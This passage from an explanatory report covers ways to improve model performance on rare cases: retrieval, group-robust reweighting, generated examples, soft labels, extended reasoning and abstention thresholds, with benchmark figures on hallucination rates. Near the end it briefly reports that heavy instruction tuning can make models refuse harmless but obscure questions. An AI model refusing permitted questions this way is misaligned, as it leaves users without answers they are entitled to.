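The method's gain could be smaller on questions that people phrase in their own words than on PopQA, because the generated questions came from templates similar to PopQA's, though they used different facts. On a second set of questions, the share for rare subjects rose only from 42.9% to 54.6%. The improved search also had trouble with unusual spellings. Zhang and colleagues gained another 4.6 points by choosing between BM25 and their own search for each question.

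Retrieval adds a search and a longer prompt to every question, and someone has to keep the documents accurate and up to date. The model may also fail to use the retrieved text. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical study in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt contained the relevant signs.

For other rare cases, there may be no useful passage to find. People rarely write that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there, and no document gives the number of legs on the dog in a new picture.

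Algayres and colleagues found a similar limit with rare words. One of their tests checks meaning by swapping words between sentences, so that a boat sleeps on a mat and a cat sails on the sea. Two others check grammar, with pairs such as "the strategist analyzes" and "the strategists analyzes". A method that resembles retrieval and needs no further training improved nearly all the models' scores on meaning but not their scores on grammar. A model may learn what a rare word means from seeing it in use without learning how its other forms behave.

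### Giving rare groups more weight

Retrieval leaves the model as it is. Developers can instead change what training rewards. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which counts each group of cases in proportion to its frequency:

$$\min_\theta \sum_g \pi_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\pi_g$ is the share of the data in group $g$ and $L_g$ is the average loss on that group. The simplest form of reweighting replaces $\pi_g$ with equal weights. Group-robust training goes further and minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

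$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

In practice, training repeatedly raises the weight of the groups with the highest losses. As the model improves on one group, the weight moves to another.

Group-robust training can make a model worse on common cases, as Huang and colleagues' simplified network shows. In the earlier example, a common task made up 99% of cases and a rare one 1%, and a network with room for nine features used all of them for the common task. Group-robust training would give five features to the common task and four to the rare one. The unlearned share of the rare task would fall from 100% to about 13%, while that of the common task would rise from 6.4% to 11%. The average loss would rise by about half, from 0.121 to 0.182. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the rare errors matter. It might well be for a self-driving car, but a developer who compares models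 by their average scores would see only that the average had worsened.

A larger network avoids some of this drawback but creates a different problem. If it can fit every training example, the training loss is near zero for every group, so the formula has almost no effect. Developers can prevent this by limiting how closely the network fits the data, for example with weight decay. But in the addition experiment, weight decay also stopped the networks from using characters that appeared only once in training.

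Wrong labels cause more trouble. With equal weights for the two groups in the example, one case from the rare group counts as much as 99 from the common group, and so does one mistake. Group-robust training can make this worse. Suppose 30% of the labels in a rare group with two possible answers are wrong, and nothing in the examples shows which. The lowest log loss a model can reach there without memorizing mistakes is

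$$-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 0.61 .$$

If wrong labels keep the rare group's loss above the common group's loss of 0.05, training will keep putting weight on the rare group however well the model has learned it. The model can then reduce that loss only by memorizing the wrong labels. People are also more likely to disagree about some unusual cases, so the groups that most need extra weight may have the least reliable labels.

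Reweighting can't add information either. A model trained on 99 copies of one penguin photo still sees only one penguin from one side. Ma, Jiao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition* that if the few examples of a rare category don't represent it well, no adjustment of sampling or losses will teach a model what those examples leave out.

The evidence on making frequencies more equal is mixed, since an unequal frequency can mislead a model about one rare case and help it with another. More equal frequencies helped Chan and colleagues' small models learn to compare countries by size instead of by how often text mentions them. But in Misra and Mahowald's text, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, which is a clue that "a beautiful five days" is better than "a five beautiful days". When they removed sentences until adjectives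 and numbers were equally common after "a" or "an", models that had never seen phrases like "a beautiful five days" scored them lower. Removing the same amount of text at random lowered the scores less.

Someone also has to define the groups. This is feasible for types of road scene or species of bird, but ordinary text has no labels for questions in which an object has to be at the destination. A developer who could list all such questions in advance would already have solved much of the problem.

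### Generating rare examples

If the data contains too few rare cases, developers can make more. For images, Ma and colleagues describe a simple method that pastes objects from rare categories onto backgrounds from common ones. A classifier trained only on pictures of cows on grass could then also be trained on pictures of cows on a beach.

The new examples have to differ from the originals by the right amount. If they are too similar, they teach nothing new. If they are too different, they may no longer fit their labels, as with a dog that has long wings. Ma and colleagues propose measuring this with

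$$\text{FDG} = \frac{V_{\text{all}} - V_{\text{original}}}{V_{\text{original}}},$$

where FDG stands for feature diversity gain and $V$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much space the examples occupy in a network's internal representation. Adding 100 identical pictures to 100 originals could lower the measure to as little as −0.5, because the set as a whole becomes less varied. The researchers report that accuracy was highest at intermediate values. They also warn that generating examples before removing wrong labels can multiply the mistakes.

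Variety matters for language too. Misra and Mahowald split their 2,448 sentences into two halves, one with more varied wording, and trained separate models with each half. Models trained with the more varied half generally scored new instances higher, though varying the numbers made little difference.

RPDR is a more recent test of generated data. Zhang and colleagues turned Wikidata facts about little-known subjects into about 86,000 question-answer pairs for PopQA. They then trained a second model to reconstruct a text from the list of numbers Contriever assigned to it. They kept about 22,000 examples that this model could reconstruct well, because they expected Contriever to learn from those more easily.

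Training on randomly chosen examples raised the share of successful searches for PopQA's rare subjects from 52.3% to 66.8%, and training on the selected ones raised it to 74.5%. So most of the gain came from training on generated questions, however they were chosen. But on the second test, random examples slightly lowered success for common and fairly rare subjects. Examples that the second model couldn't reconstruct also made the search worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on rare questions disrupts what the search model has already learned.

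The facts in RPDR came from a database, but a language model that writes its own training data can't supply facts it lacks, and it may leave out rare cases even when it could describe them. Algayres and colleagues cite earlier work showing that generated text overrepresents frequent words. Repeated rounds of generation and training lose more rare cases. In the example of 10,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps about 3,760 kinds. If a second model learned that output perfectly, sampling from it in the same way would leave about 1,560, and a third round would leave about 700.

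People may also have to check the altered pictures. Most of Gemini's attempts to change an animal's number of legs, for example, were unusable. Training on too many altered pictures could also bias a model toward unusual answers. Examples in the prompt had a slight effect of this kind in Wang and colleagues' tests, making models less accurate on ordinary animals.

### Keeping the full spread of answers

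More examples won't help if people disagree about what the right label is. In that case developers can train on the whole spread of human answers instead of the majority's. If a share $q(y)$ of people give answer $y$, and the model gives it probability $p(y)$, the loss becomes

$$L = -\sum_y q(y)\ln p(y),$$

which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares. Suppose 60% of people consider a comment toxic. A model that predicts 60% has a loss of 0.67, while one that has learned the majority label and predicts 99% has a loss of 1.85. Training on the majority label alone would reward the second model.

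Collecting many judgements per comment matters most for rare cases, because the data has too few similar comments to reveal how people are divided. Five people aren't enough, since if 60% of all people would agree, the share among those five will typically be off by about 22 percentage points. Asking a hundred people reduces the error to about 5 points but costs twenty times as much.

Developers can save money by asking five people about each case first, and the other 95 only if the five disagree. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases have 95% agreement and the other 100 have 60% agreement. The first five people will disagree on about 91% of the contested cases and 23% of the clear ones. This takes about 33,000 judgements instead of 100,000, and misses about nine of the contested cases.

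The spread of people's answers is a better record of opinion than a majority vote, but it isn't a better guide to the truth. If 60% of people don't know about an exception, a model trained on that spread will learn to give the usual rule 60% of the time. With greedy decoding, users will still see only the majority view.

### Reasoning for longer

A model may also do better on rare cases if it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each word it writes becomes input for the next prediction, so it can break an unusual question into several ordinary ones. For example, it may never have seen a question about walking to a car wash, but it has probably learned what happens at a car wash.

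How much reasoning helps depends on what the model lacks. In Calderon and colleagues' study, reasoning helped models recall many facts they had stored, but it did little for accuracy on the altered pictures in *CounterCount*. Writing out its reasoning gives a model more chances to recall a fact, but not another look at the picture. What a model reasons about can also matter more than how long it reasons. On questions like the car wash one, general instructions to think step by step rarely helped, but writing down the task did help in short prompts.

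Extra reasoning is expensive. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad set of tasks, the cost per task was $0.82 at the lowest reasoning effort and $3.26 at the highest, about four times as much. Many of those tasks are long and complex, so a simple everyday question would cost less.

On factual questions, raising a model's effort setting from "xhigh" to the maximum seems to help little. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% at "xhigh" and 68% at its maximum. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better at its maximum than at "xhigh". Both settings already involve a lot of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much reasoning itself helps. But a model can't work out an arbitrary fact that it never learned.

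### Declining to answer

When a model lacks a fact and has no way to look it up, the best response may be to say so. Whether it should depends on what a mistake costs. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and declining is worth 0, a model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c} .$$

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer earns, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many, the threshold rises to 90%. If there is no penalty, the model should always guess. As Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out, tests that don't penalize wrong answers encourage developers to build models that attempt every question. When the firm introduced its AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested gave more wrong answers than right ones.

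The test's main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions declined}} .$$

This is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or no answer. It slightly understates guessing, because lucky guesses count as right answers.

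Leading models differ widely on this measure. In the current version of the test, from October 2026, the lowest rates are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but its published scores imply a rate of about 69%. It answered 68% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and about 5% incorrectly.

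Claude Fable 5.1 scores nine points higher on accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the main score, 54 to 46. The two would tie if a wrong answer lost about half as many points as a right one earns. Artificial Analysis' overall index gives accuracy twice as much weight as a low hallucination rate, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so developers still have a good reason to improve both.

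A low rate isn't enough by itself, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate but isn't among the three models with the highest main scores, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. The figures don't show how much of the shortfall is due to caution and how much to missing knowledge.

Models can become more cautious without becoming less accurate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The newer model probably also knew more, so its accuracy could have risen even if it lost some right answers by guessing less. The firm removed the easiest questions in October, so these figures aren't directly comparable with later ones.

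Badhe and colleagues report that heavy instruction tuning can also make models too cautious, so that they refuse harmless questions just because they are obscure. Someone who needs to know when a little-known councillor held office is better off with a refusal than an invented date, but still doesn't have the answer.

Declining to answer helps only if a model is less confident when it is wrong, and a strong default can make it confident in a wrong answer. When the car wash was 10 metres away, Qwen3-32B favoured walking, the wrong answer, by odds of about 130 to 1, so it would have given that answer even under a rule that required 99% confidence. A self-driving car can't always decline. If it meets a falling scooter, it has to do something, and stopping in the middle of the road may be the wrong choice.
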